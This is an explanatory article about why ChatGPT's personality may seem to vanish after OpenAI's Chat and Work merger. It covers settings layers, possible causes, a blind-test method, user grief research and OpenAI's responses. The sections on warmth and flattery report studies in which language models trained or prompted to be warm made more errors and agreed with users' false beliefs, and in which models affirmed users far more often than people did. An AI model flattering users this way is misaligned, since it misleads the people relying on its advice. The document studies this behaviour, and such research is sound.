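Suppose a nurse who is training for a race uses the Friendly preset, with the finer settings at Default. She now uses her rowing machine as a clothes rack. She once called it Gerald, and she and ChatGPT have a running joke that Gerald is her disappointed coach. She has already mentioned him once today. The table shows roughly what the model might receive. The wording is invented, and the real text would be much longer.

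| Layer | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| System prompt | You are ChatGPT. Here are today's date, your tools and OpenAI's rules. |
| Preset | Be warm and chatty, with light wit. |
| Custom instructions | Tease me when I make excuses. Don't end with a question. |
| Memory | She works night shifts. She has a 10 km race in January. Her left knee gets sore. |
| Conversation | Some earlier messages about Gerald, then: "Skipped my run. It was raining." |

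ChatGPT might reply: "Gerald has heard about the rain and is not impressed. You'd just come off a night shift, though, so I'd get some sleep and do 20 easy minutes tomorrow. January is still a few weeks away, and a day off won't hurt that knee."

If she sends the same message in a new chat, the reply probably won't mention Gerald. The reply could mention him if the joke was saved to memory and the software includes it, but the software may not search for a rowing machine when the message is about rain.

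Without memory, ChatGPT would no longer mention the runner's night shift, race or knee. It might still tease her about the rain in the same voice, but its advice would suit any runner. She might say it had lost its personality, even though only those three facts were missing.

Without the custom instructions, the reply would probably be kinder and might end with an offer of a new training plan. Removing her preset might make less difference. The Default preset is clear and neutral, but ChatGPT would still have her instructions to tease, so it would probably make the same joke more drily.

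She can't remove the system prompt. If OpenAI added an instruction to keep replies shorter, the joke might be the first thing to go. If OpenAI replaced the model, the reply could sound like somebody else even if all the text in the table stayed the same. Her settings page wouldn't show why in either case.

A user who has chosen the Friendly style, written custom instructions and let ChatGPT remember facts about her would lose the instructions and the remembered facts if she moved to a custom GPT. ChatGPT should also leave the Friendly style out of an email it drafts for her, such as one telling her running club that she will miss a session, even if she hasn't changed her settings.

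She could check part of this herself by sending the same message in a temporary chat with the Unpersonalized option, which leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins. If the reply is similar, most of what she likes comes from the model, the system prompt or possibly the preset.

### Why a lost personality is hard to rebuild

The nurse could restore her preset and two instructions in a minute. Users' data exports include their custom instructions. Gerald is harder to restore because he came from one remark and weeks of replies, and she never wrote an instruction about him.

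A user who jokes about a rowing machine called Gerald could ask ChatGPT to remember him. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind. But a note that she jokes about Gerald would leave out when the joke comes up and what makes it funny.

She also can't see everything that shaped the old replies. The memory summary leaves out some details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor. What ChatGPT draws from past chats also changes over time. If she turned off its use of her chat history, OpenAI would schedule what ChatGPT had remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. ChatGPT could later build new memories from the chats that remained, but might not pick out the same things.

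Even a complete copy of the text might not bring the personality back, because a different model may respond to it differently. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and other older models, it moved existing conversations to newer models, so users could still see their earlier messages but a different model wrote the next reply. A new model can also change how replies look. Since Chat moved to GPT-6 in October, OpenAI has let it add diagrams and interactive elements to answers automatically.

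OpenAI also trains its models on how people use custom instructions, partly so that the models adapt "without overdoing it". An update could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of an instruction such as "tease me when I make excuses".

On OpenAI's forum, the user ginasandra described something similar in *Why does personalization work perfectly one day and get ignored the next?* They had gone back to short phrases such as "use quick and clever humor", which had given GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 a personality they loved. With GPT-5.5, that personality would return one day, but in a new chat the next day the instructions seemed to be "just a suggestion".

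The change of model can't explain the day-to-day differences unless OpenAI was also adjusting GPT-5.5 between those days. Chance could explain them, or each new chat may have included different memories. Such short phrases also leave most of the personality to the model. More detailed instructions might leave less to it, but ginasandra had tried about a dozen versions and still thought the vague ones worked best.

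## What could the merger change in how ChatGPT talks?

The merger could change how ChatGPT talks by changing the model that replies, the instructions OpenAI gives it, or the personal settings and memories that reach it. OpenAI's help pages don't describe any of these for the merged version, so the possible causes have to be judged mostly from how Chat and Work worked before the merger.

### What OpenAI has published about each mode

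| | Chat | Work | Merged experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, plus some older models | Unknown |
| Preset and finer settings | Apply | Unknown | Unknown |
| Custom instructions | Apply | Probably apply | Unknown |
| Memory | Applies | Probably applies | Unknown |
| Projects | All | All except those with project-only memory | Unknown |
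| System prompt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two "probably" entries for Work rest on indirect evidence. OpenAI says in its help page on Work that sharing a scheduled task does not share the user's saved memories or custom instructions. It would have little reason to mention this if Work ignored memories and instructions, though it may only be reassuring people about privacy.

Users' accounts are no more conclusive. In *How to Use the New ChatGPT*, a newsletter guide to Chat, Work and Codex, aiblewmymind says custom instructions apply globally unless a project's own instructions override them. In *Why I’m Defaulting to ChatGPT Work*, sfeilden prefers Work for finishing things but still usually starts in Chat, where custom instructions, context and memory give "the best starting point". Work may make less use of them, or sfeilden may just find Chat a better place to think.

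Users can start either a Chat or Work conversation in a project, and Work will use the project's context. But Work is not available in projects with project-only memory, which keeps out everything ChatGPT remembers from elsewhere, according to an August release note from OpenAI.

OpenAI's help page on usage limits describes the merger as bringing "the agentic capabilities of Work into the main ChatGPT experience". Read literally, this means that Chat gains new abilities and otherwise stays the same, with the user's settings intact. But the sentence explains a change in billing, and OpenAI may not have chosen the words with personality in mind.

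### Settings or memory that didn't carry over

The merged version leaving out users' instructions and memories is the cause that best fits the wording of TechRadar's headline. Someone who worked hard on a personality had probably written instructions or spent months building up shared references, and "completely gone" suggests that many things vanished at once. With a new model alone, ChatGPT would still have known the user's nickname and tried to follow the instructions.

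The headline is weak evidence for this, because people also say "completely" when they mean "noticeably". No other tester is known to have reported missing settings, and it would be strange for OpenAI to leave personalisation out of its main product on purpose.

Project-only memory is the most likely place for a deliberate gap. A novelist might use a project with this setting to keep details of their own life out of a character's voice. If the merged version has the same restriction as Work, the novelist would have to either do without the new abilities in that project or switch it to default memory, which lets those details in. The switch can take a few hours to take effect, so replies might be inconsistent at first. Shared projects can't be switched.

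A user with this problem would notice missing facts and broken rules more than a new voice. For example, the nurse who asked ChatGPT to tease her and never end with a question might write "Skipped my run. It was raining" and now get a kind reply that ends with a question. She could ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her, as aiblewmymind recommends. One forgotten joke would be weak evidence of this problem, because ChatGPT doesn't use every memory in every reply.

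### A system prompt written for tasks

The merged version's system prompt almost certainly differs from Chat's. An agent needs instructions on which tools it can use, when to ask for approval and how to hand over a finished file, and the system prompt is the obvious place for them. OpenAI already writes separate instructions for Codex, including one to stop mentioning goblins, and it built Work on Codex technology.

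The new text is much less certain to make ChatGPT colder. A system prompt can contain both pages about spreadsheets and an instruction to be warm, and OpenAI could have kept Chat's guidance on tone word for word. The risk is that guidance suited to tasks, such as an instruction to be brief and report results, also affects replies to people who only want to talk.

Tasks could also affect tone by adding different kinds of text to the conversation. If ChatGPT reads six emails and a hotel's cancellation policy after 20 playful messages, the latest text isn't playful. The old jokes would probably still be available to the model, since GPT-6.1 Sol can take in 500,000 tokens at once in Work, or about 1,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each. But the emails and the policy could also influence the tone of its reply.

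If the system prompt were the cause, the user would see the change in every new chat at once, including temporary chats with personalisation turned off. The nurse might get sound advice without Gerald, such as "Understood. Run 20 easy minutes tomorrow instead."

### A different model or effort level

The choice of model is the best-documented difference between Chat and Work, and it confused people before the merger. TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT*, published in September, explained why GPT-6 had arrived in ChatGPT but wasn't available in Chat. Even after Chat moved to GPT-6 Sol in October, an OpenAI help page still listed that model as unavailable in regular conversations. OpenAI probably meant that users couldn't pick it by name, because a later version of the page explains that GPT-6 Sol runs Chat's GPT-6 option but doesn't appear separately in the menu.

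A merged version needs a single starting model. If OpenAI chose Work's default, testers used to GPT-6 Sol would have moved to a GPT-6.2 model when they got the merged version. OpenAI could instead have kept Chat's model for conversation and used another only for tasks, in which case the voice might change only when the user requested one.

In Work, users can also get a new model without choosing one. The Default option has a slider that combines models and reasoning levels, so moving it can change both. In its 26 October release notes, OpenAI warned that some Plus and Pro subscribers who had not moved the slider might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium in place of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. If the merged version has the same slider, its users could find that ChatGPT talks differently for the same reasons.

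Effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it replies, is a weaker candidate. Chat's settings run from Instant to Extra High, with Pro above them, while Work's run from Light up to Max and Ultra. Switching from Instant to a higher setting would make replies slower and probably more thorough, which could spoil a quick exchange of jokes. It would probably have less effect on the kind of jokes ChatGPT makes.

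A model change would leave the user's facts and instructions in place but alter the phrasing, humour and length of replies. Layout could be another clue, because GPT-6 in Chat can add diagrams and interactive elements to its answers except at the Pro setting. The early testers were all Pro subscribers, and any who had always used that setting would notice if calculators and charts began to appear.

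A new model isn't necessarily worse at keeping a voice. aiblewmymind gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest model, a written description of their own writing style. In several places, it matched the style much better than Anthropic's Claude did. This tested how well the model imitated the user's prose, which is easier to describe than the manner of a good conversation partner.

### Replies treated as tasks

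The merged ChatGPT has to decide whether a message calls for an answer or for a piece of work, and could get this wrong. A user who writes "I should really sort out my wardrobe" might want a plan or a search for storage boxes, or might not be asking for anything.

It would be a mistake for the merged ChatGPT to handle casual conversation the way Work handles tasks. According to aiblewmymind, Work is "built for tasks rather than conversation" and takes minutes to respond where Chat takes seconds. sfeilden likes its Plan mode, in which ChatGPT asks the user what outcome they want, who will use it, what limits apply and where it should stop for approval. Those questions are sensible for a client report, but they would be exhausting in small talk.

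Work mode can lack even small playful features. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's image tool in September, some people could play Snake while they waited for a picture, but not in Work mode. Image templates weren't available in Work yet either, so the game may have been missing only because OpenAI hadn't added it yet.

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary conversation now works like this. Users select Plan mode themselves, so a merged version wouldn't have to apply it to every message. OpenAI is also keeping Instant and leaving it out of the shared allowance, which suggests that it expects people will still have quick conversations. And an agent can reply without using its tools, for example by answering a joke with one line, as Chat does.

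This would be the easiest cause to recognise, because the user would notice progress steps, long waits, requests for approval or a document they hadn't asked for. The nurse who skipped her run might receive a revised training plan as a spreadsheet. A screenshot would be enough to show others the problem.

### A fault in the test version

OpenAI gave the merged version to a small group to find problems before a wider release, and lost settings could be one of them. ChatGPT has had a similar problem before. The TechRadar writer's projects seemed to vanish in the summer, and aiblewmymind couldn't find old projects in the new desktop app, though they were still on the web. OpenAI now says on its help page that existing projects do appear in the app.

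No tester is known to have found such a fault in the merged version, and OpenAI hasn't announced one. A temporary fault is also a convenient explanation, because it could produce almost any change in tone.

A fault would probably be less consistent than a deliberate change. The personality might appear on the phone but not on the web, or return without the user doing anything. If it seems to have gone, it makes sense to check another device before rewriting any instructions.

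### Changes that only happened at the same time

OpenAI launched the GPT-6.2 models in November, close to the start of the test. Chat kept its existing models, so people who used only the Chat tab couldn't have encountered the new ones. In Work, OpenAI automatically moved new chats that used Astra or Sol through the Default option to the new version, while people in existing chats could keep the model they had. Someone who tried Work that month might have blamed the merger for the way a new model talked. If the merged version itself uses GPT-6.2, the launch partly explains the change in how ChatGPT talks.

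The new version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 29 October, is an unlikely cause because publishing it doesn't change a model already in use. OpenAI would have to retrain the model or edit its system prompt. Chat had moved to GPT-6 three weeks before that date, although OpenAI may have trained that model with a draft of the new text.

The content of the revision also doesn't explain the complaint well. If users' own style preferences now count for more, that should help people who had crafted a personality. The revision could still have made ChatGPT blander by default if Mowshowitz is right that it plays down curiosity, but users with detailed instructions should notice this less than most people.

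The retirement of custom GPTs could remove a whole character, but the dates don't fit a November complaint from a Pro subscriber, because existing custom GPTs still work on personal accounts, including Pro. The firm dates are for large organisations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), affected workspaces could start moving GPTs to plugins on 22 September and lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October. They can keep their existing GPTs until 11 December, or until 11 February 2027 if they have an approved delay.

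The retirement may cause more confusion in December, when an office worker could lose a custom GPT the same month the usage rules change. People who talk to ChatGPT aloud may have a similar experience, because OpenAI will retire two older voice options, Advanced and Standard Voice, on 11 December, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Almost all voice users have already moved to the newer GPT-Live, but the rest will hear a different ChatGPT whether or not they have the merged version.

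If the speaker in TechRadar's headline really was a tester, the most likely causes seem to be a different model and missing settings. The documents give more support to a different model, but missing settings fit the complaint better. The system prompt almost certainly changed, but its effect on tone is unknown.

### A blind test

A user could test whether the merged version talks differently by comparing replies without knowing which version each came from. They would need access to both versions, and an early tester may have lost the old tabs. A second account might still have them, and since 30 October people have been able to stay signed in to two accounts in ChatGPT's phone apps.

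The user would write 20 messages like the ones they normally send, mostly conversation rather than errands. They would send each one in a new chat in both versions, with the same model, effort level, preset and custom instructions. They would turn memory off in both, because a second account won't have the same memories. If the merged version doesn't offer the same model, the test can still show a difference, but not whether the model or something else caused it.

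A friend would then copy the 40 replies into a plain document, remove anything that gave away the version, and toss a coin to decide which reply in each pair came first. Chat has a setting on the web that reduces visual elements, which would make this easier. The user would then read each pair and say which reply came from the old Chat.

Someone only guessing would get about 10 pairs right. Of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences of right and wrong answers, 21,700 contain at least 15 right answers, so guessing would produce a score of 15 or more about 2% of the time.

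A score below 15 wouldn't prove that the versions were the same, because a user who could recognise the old Chat in 70% of pairs would reach 15 only about 42% of the time. More pairs would make that ability easier to detect. It would also help if the user marked which reply they preferred, since they might recognise the old Chat by its longer paragraphs but like the new one better.

If the user can tell the versions apart, the next step is to change one layer at a time, with new messages in each round:

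1. Clear the custom instructions and set the preset to Default in both versions. If the user can no longer tell the replies apart, the merged version was probably handling those settings differently. If they still can, and the model is the same, the system prompt or the surrounding software is the likelier cause.
2. Stay in the merged version and change only the model, and then only the effort level. This shows how much each one matters.
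3. Stay in the merged version, turn memory back on, and compare temporary chats with and without personalisation. The custom instructions should still be blank and the same plugins should be available in both, or there should be none. The messages should be ones that a good memory would help with. If the user can't tell these replies apart, memory may not be reaching the model.

Temporary chats suit the last round because they don't create new memories, so the first ten messages can't influence the next ten. The user has to set personalisation when opening each chat and can't change it later.

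The more rounds a user runs, the more likely they are to get a high score by luck. Someone who guesses every time has about a 10% chance of scoring 15 or more at least once in five rounds. A surprising result is worth repeating before the user posts it online.

People who don't have the merged version can run a similar test if their account offers GPT-6 Sol in Work. They could send the same messages to it and to Chat's GPT-6 option, which uses the same model, at similar effort levels. A clear difference in tone would suggest that Work's instructions and software change it even without a new model, although OpenAI has sometimes given Chat its own version of a model under a shared name.

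## What happens to people when a familiar chatbot changes?

Researchers have found that some people grieve when a chatbot they use regularly changes its manner, both with companion apps and with ChatGPT. Nobody has yet published a study of the merged version. Most people in the earlier research lost more than a tester would lose in the merger, and they were often closer to their chatbot.

### Grief after two updates

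Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared what users wrote before and after two major chatbot updates. In February 2023, Replika, an app that offers AI friends and partners, suddenly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model before it. The team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT. For the 30 days before and after each update, they classified posts by tone and main emotion, and noted any mention of loss or mental health. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article in the Harvard Gazette, describes their paper in Nature Human Behaviour.

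The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Users of both said their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else", much like the complaint in TechRadar's headline. Among posts that expressed this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are percentages of posts about loss, not of all users.

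De Freitas acknowledges that the team measured language and made no clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. They may also have fewer offline friends than most people, though he suspects the apps' design contributes too.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about the Replika case, based on 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, because people were posting about four times as much overall. Some of the shift in tone could therefore come from upset users posting more often rather than from the average user feeling worse.

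The researchers checked whether the shift was seasonal. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. This is a very large difference (1.84 standard deviations). After another Replika update, in June 2023, the negative share fell by 4 points, so users don't protest every change.

In a survey from the same paper, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. On disappointment, Replika and a favourite app both scored about 75. People may therefore be as disappointed to lose a favourite app as a companion, but mourn only the companion. Much of the anger about ChatGPT's usage limits sounds more like disappointment than mourning.

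De Freitas and colleagues think that users mourn when the chatbot no longer seems to be the same individual. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports some support for this. In a survey soon after the Replika update, users who perceived a change of identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. De Freitas and colleagues expected a similar effect if the chatbot's manner became colder, or if a new feature, even a useful one, damaged the relationship.

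Their prediction about new features is the most relevant here, because the merger gives Chat new abilities. Someone who now gets progress reports instead of jokes might feel that they are talking to somebody else. But a Pro subscriber whose ChatGPT has become less funny will probably not react as strongly as Replika users did to the 2023 update. In the mourning survey, 49% of people saw their Replika as a partner, and some users experienced the update as sexual rejection.

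### What people missed about GPT-4o

Reactions to the loss of GPT-4o are closer to the present case because they concern ChatGPT itself. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, soon restored it, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyse their posts.

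| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts with the hashtag | 1,482, including replies | 61,846, without replies |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Languages | English | 38 |
| Coding | Two people coded every post | GPT-4o mini applied Wu's categories |

Lai found emotional attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend, in about 27% of posts. About 13% showed practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and 6% showed both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. One user with a companion called Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", although the ChatGPT app was still there.

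Neither study gives a separate figure for creative attachment. Lai treats a person who called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business as an example of practical dependence. Wu's category for personalised support and shared history includes creative projects along with work and study.

In Wu's sample, 22,879 posts gave a clear reason for keeping the model, and each could have up to two. Trust or the relationship appeared in 37% of them, the style or quality of the replies in 31%, the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%, and personalised support and shared history in 11%. That last category is the closest to a personality that someone "worked hard to craft", because it includes memory and habits of working together. Of its posts, 63% also fell under trust or the relationship, so the shared history was probably part of the bond for many of these users.

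Both researchers selected posts with a hashtag calling for the model to stay. Their figures show why campaigners wanted GPT-4o, but not how many ChatGPT users did, since people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the tag. The most persistent campaigners also count many times. Accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each.

Lai also found that 28% of posts mentioning the lost choice of model demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. Mentioning the lost choice had no significant link with the language of grief. The link with rights is partly due to Lai's definition of a rights-based protest, which includes talk of choice. Still, people can resent having a change forced on them without missing the old chatbot. The merger takes away the choice between two tabs, so it could provoke the same objection even if ChatGPT sounded the same as before.

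Users may also be wrong about what has changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, found that empathy had not changed. These users may have noticed something else, such as different phrasing or more caution, and described it as coldness. A test of empathy also wouldn't detect the loss of a private joke, so the nurse's ChatGPT could score just as well as before even if it forgot Gerald.

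### When the user made the personality

People may be more attached to a personality they have shaped themselves. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) links this to the "IKEA effect", the tendency to value something more after working on it, though it discusses the effect mainly for chatbots' on-screen avatars.

For *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues questioned 169 people in the US and UK who had customised ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar service in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions. These people are the most like the one in TechRadar's headline. Some wanted companionship, while others wanted practical help, reliable answers, playfulness, or an AI that would push back when they were wrong. Many said customising gave them a sense of ownership and control, but the researchers warn that this control may be partly an illusion because the company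 still runs the system.

The questionnaire did not cover what happens when a customised AI changes. Skjuve and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. Someone who has spent months shaping a personality might therefore be more patient than other users with one strange reply, but more upset if the whole personality disappeared.

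Users who customise a social AI in a lasting way are probably a minority. All 1,071 people who began the questionnaire had reported experience with social AI, but only 213 said clearly that they had customised one in this way.

Some people who lose a companion try to rebuild it. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines how, using more than 41,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, a survey of 43 people, and interviews. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions to a loss depend on how human the companion seemed and how final the loss appears. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, people who think the loss is reversible can get stuck trying to restore the old personality from archived chats. Early testers of the merged version could easily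 get stuck this way, because nearly everyone else still has the old Chat tab.

### Does the grief last?

Researchers don't know how long this grief usually lasts. In the Replika study, posts remained more negative than before the update, with one exception, but the data stop at the end of February, less than four weeks after the update. The researchers also compared posts from a community, so they can't tell whether any particular person recovered.

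The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* notes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which is about mental health apps, suggests that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws or degrades a source of support, and may also be a consumer protection issue. Users can have a fair complaint against the company even if their distress is not an illness.

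It is also hard to tell how much of the distress was there beforehand. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes Aalto University research in which Replika users' posts contained more signals of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. But in interviews with 18 users of AI companions, people often said they had turned to one when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup.

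### Warmth can cost accuracy

A less warm ChatGPT might give better answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without altering the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

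On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The researchers concluded that warmth was the likely cause of the extra errors.

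Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, and found that training on unaltered replies also made the models worse on many tests. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 14 points lower on a maths test after training on the unaltered replies but 2 points higher after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues mostly blame the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

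Still, when they used training data that matched the tests better, all three models did worse on an honesty test if trained to be warm about everything than if trained to vary their tone by subject. The two teams therefore disagree more about how much of the harm comes from warmth than about whether warmth in every reply can cause any damage.

The experiments with prompts are more relevant to ChatGPT's settings, because picking the Friendly preset doesn't retrain the model. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses when they asked for warmth in the system prompt. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth everywhere lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. A prompt asking for warmth about feelings and directness about facts produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. Users could put the same request in their custom instructions,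 though neither team tested ChatGPT's presets or any GPT-6 model.

### Flattery is a different problem

A reply can be warm without being flattering. "That sounds exhausting, but I think you owe her an apology" is kind even though it disagrees with the user. "Correct. She is at fault" is cold, but it is also flattering if the user is to blame. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

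*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment with live chats about personal conflicts. People who talked to a sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right (by about 1.1 points on the study's rating scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (0.5 points). They also rated its replies higher (0.4 points) and were more likely to want to use it again (0.5 points). The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises what appears to be a later version of the research, with 2,405 participants. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

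Missing an old personality is therefore weak evidence either that it was good for the user or that it flattered them. Some of the people Skjuve and colleagues questioned had customised their AI to challenge them. If the merged version ignored such an instruction, it would probably flatter them more than the old one did.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree with users more when they have context from earlier interactions. A ChatGPT that had lost its memory of a user might therefore be less enjoyable to talk to but give better criticism.

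### Dependence and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people dependent on it. They had 981 people use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

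In one study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have led to the longer use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a later trial that included one, assigning 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

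The comparison between voices is stronger evidence about the effect of a chatbot's manner, because Fang and colleagues assigned the voices at random. After adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than people using text, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, though this advantage faded with heavy use. But the engaging voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time could hide some of the voice's effect.

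Two later trials looked at relationship-seeking and personalisation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to models that sought a relationship more or less strongly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this relationship-seeking had some effects on attachment. In the second trial, giving the AI access to earlier chats made people see it more as a friend than a tool, but did not affect their enjoyment or social and emotional health.

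Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial in which 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Depending on their group, the AI had summaries of their earlier conversations, their answers to a long questionnaire, or no personal information. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. This suggests that regular users could feel close to ChatGPT even without memory. However, the researchers designed the personalisation themselves, and five days is much shorter than the months some users spend shaping a chatbot's personality.

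None of these trials covers ChatGPT's heaviest users. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT study averaged 28 minutes a day, far less than the subscriber in 虎嗅网's article who was planning to cancel.

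## How has OpenAI responded, now and in earlier disputes?

OpenAI appears not to have replied publicly to the complaint about lost personality. No statement about how the merged ChatGPT talks has turned up in its release notes, help pages or the news coverage up to 7 December 2026. Its public statements about the merger cover the rollout, the new abilities and the usage limits.

### What OpenAI has done since November

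Despite the complaints about limits, OpenAI started its test on 24 November, about three weeks after announcing it by email. Punto Informatico thought the feedback was easy to guess, but people without the merged version couldn't have told OpenAI whether it was pleasant to talk to. A small test is a sensible way to find out, provided OpenAI asks the testers about conversation as well as tasks. It hasn't published its questions or any results.

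The December schedule seems unchanged. Five days into the test, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still expected the wider rollout to begin in December. OpenAI had never given a date for the merged interface, so it could postpone the interface without breaking a promise.

OpenAI has not announced any change to the merged version in response to criticism, or a way for testers to return to a separate Chat. Two older routes back are also closing. One is ChatGPT Classic, the desktop app from before July, which OpenAI will retire on 30 January 2027, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026). Testers could try it until then, but it is unclear whether those with the merged version would see the old Chat there.

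The other route was on phones, where OpenAI began rolling out a redesigned app in November, separately from the merger, and at first let people switch back to the classic interface. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more* that this option disappeared after an update around the start of December. Some users say they are stuck in Work mode and can't open regular or temporary chats. Others find that the app keeps going back to GPT-6.2 Instant after they pick another model.

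Keverenge treats both problems as possible bugs. Either could make ChatGPT sound different to someone outside the merger test, so complaints in December about a colder ChatGPT will be even harder to trace than the one in TechRadar's headline. The second problem also suggests that a GPT-6.2 model has reached ordinary conversations on some phones, although Chat was still using older models at the start of the month.

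OpenAI staff have answered some complaints about the phone app. Justin Bleuel said on 7 December that the company had moved the "New chat" button into a menu to simplify the app. He demonstrated three other ways to start a chat, asked whether they were beginning to feel natural, and hinted that the button could return. A support representative offered to pass on a request for coloured project icons but gave no date.

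These requests are much easier to answer than a complaint about personality, because OpenAI would know when it had put a button back.

### What affected users can try

OpenAI's documentation suggests several things to check. None is a proven fix, and nobody has published a test of them in the merged version.

- Check the model and effort level, especially after reopening the phone app. If ChatGPT has moved to Instant, switching back may be enough.
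- Check the personality preset and the finer settings.
- Rewrite the custom instructions. In 2025 an editor who missed the older ChatGPT added "Be talkative and conversational" and found that it helped a good deal, according to TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality*. The nurse with the rowing machine could be more exact: "When I skip a run, give me one disappointed line from Gerald, then some practical advice." It is worth keeping the old wording, since ginasandra found that vaguer phrases worked better.
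- Review what ChatGPT remembers. Since June, OpenAI has let users read the memory summary, see sources for a reply, and return to the older system of saved memories. The older system might suit someone who wants a short, fixed list of facts. They should copy the newer summary before switching.
- Save some good replies from old chats and put them in a project as examples, though a running joke may be harder to imitate than a writing style.
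- Send OpenAI an old reply and a new reply to the same message. The company says it is collecting feedback, and a pair of replies would be more useful than "it feels cold".

As with the blind test, it is best to change one thing at a time.

### Four earlier disputes

OpenAI has upset users with changes to ChatGPT several times since 2025, and it hasn't always reacted in the same way.

| Change | Main complaint | What OpenAI did | How long it took |
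|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users missed a model they were attached to | Restored it for paying users, then retired it in February 2026 | Days to restore; about six months to retire |
| Arrival of GPT-5, August 2025 | Replies felt cold | Added presets and tone controls | Three to four months |
| New desktop app, July 2026 | Chat was hard to find and old conversations seemed to be missing | Put Chat back in front and restored the history | About a week |
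| Retirement of two voice modes, announced November 2026 | Users preferred the older modes | Kept to the planned date | No known reversal after four weeks |

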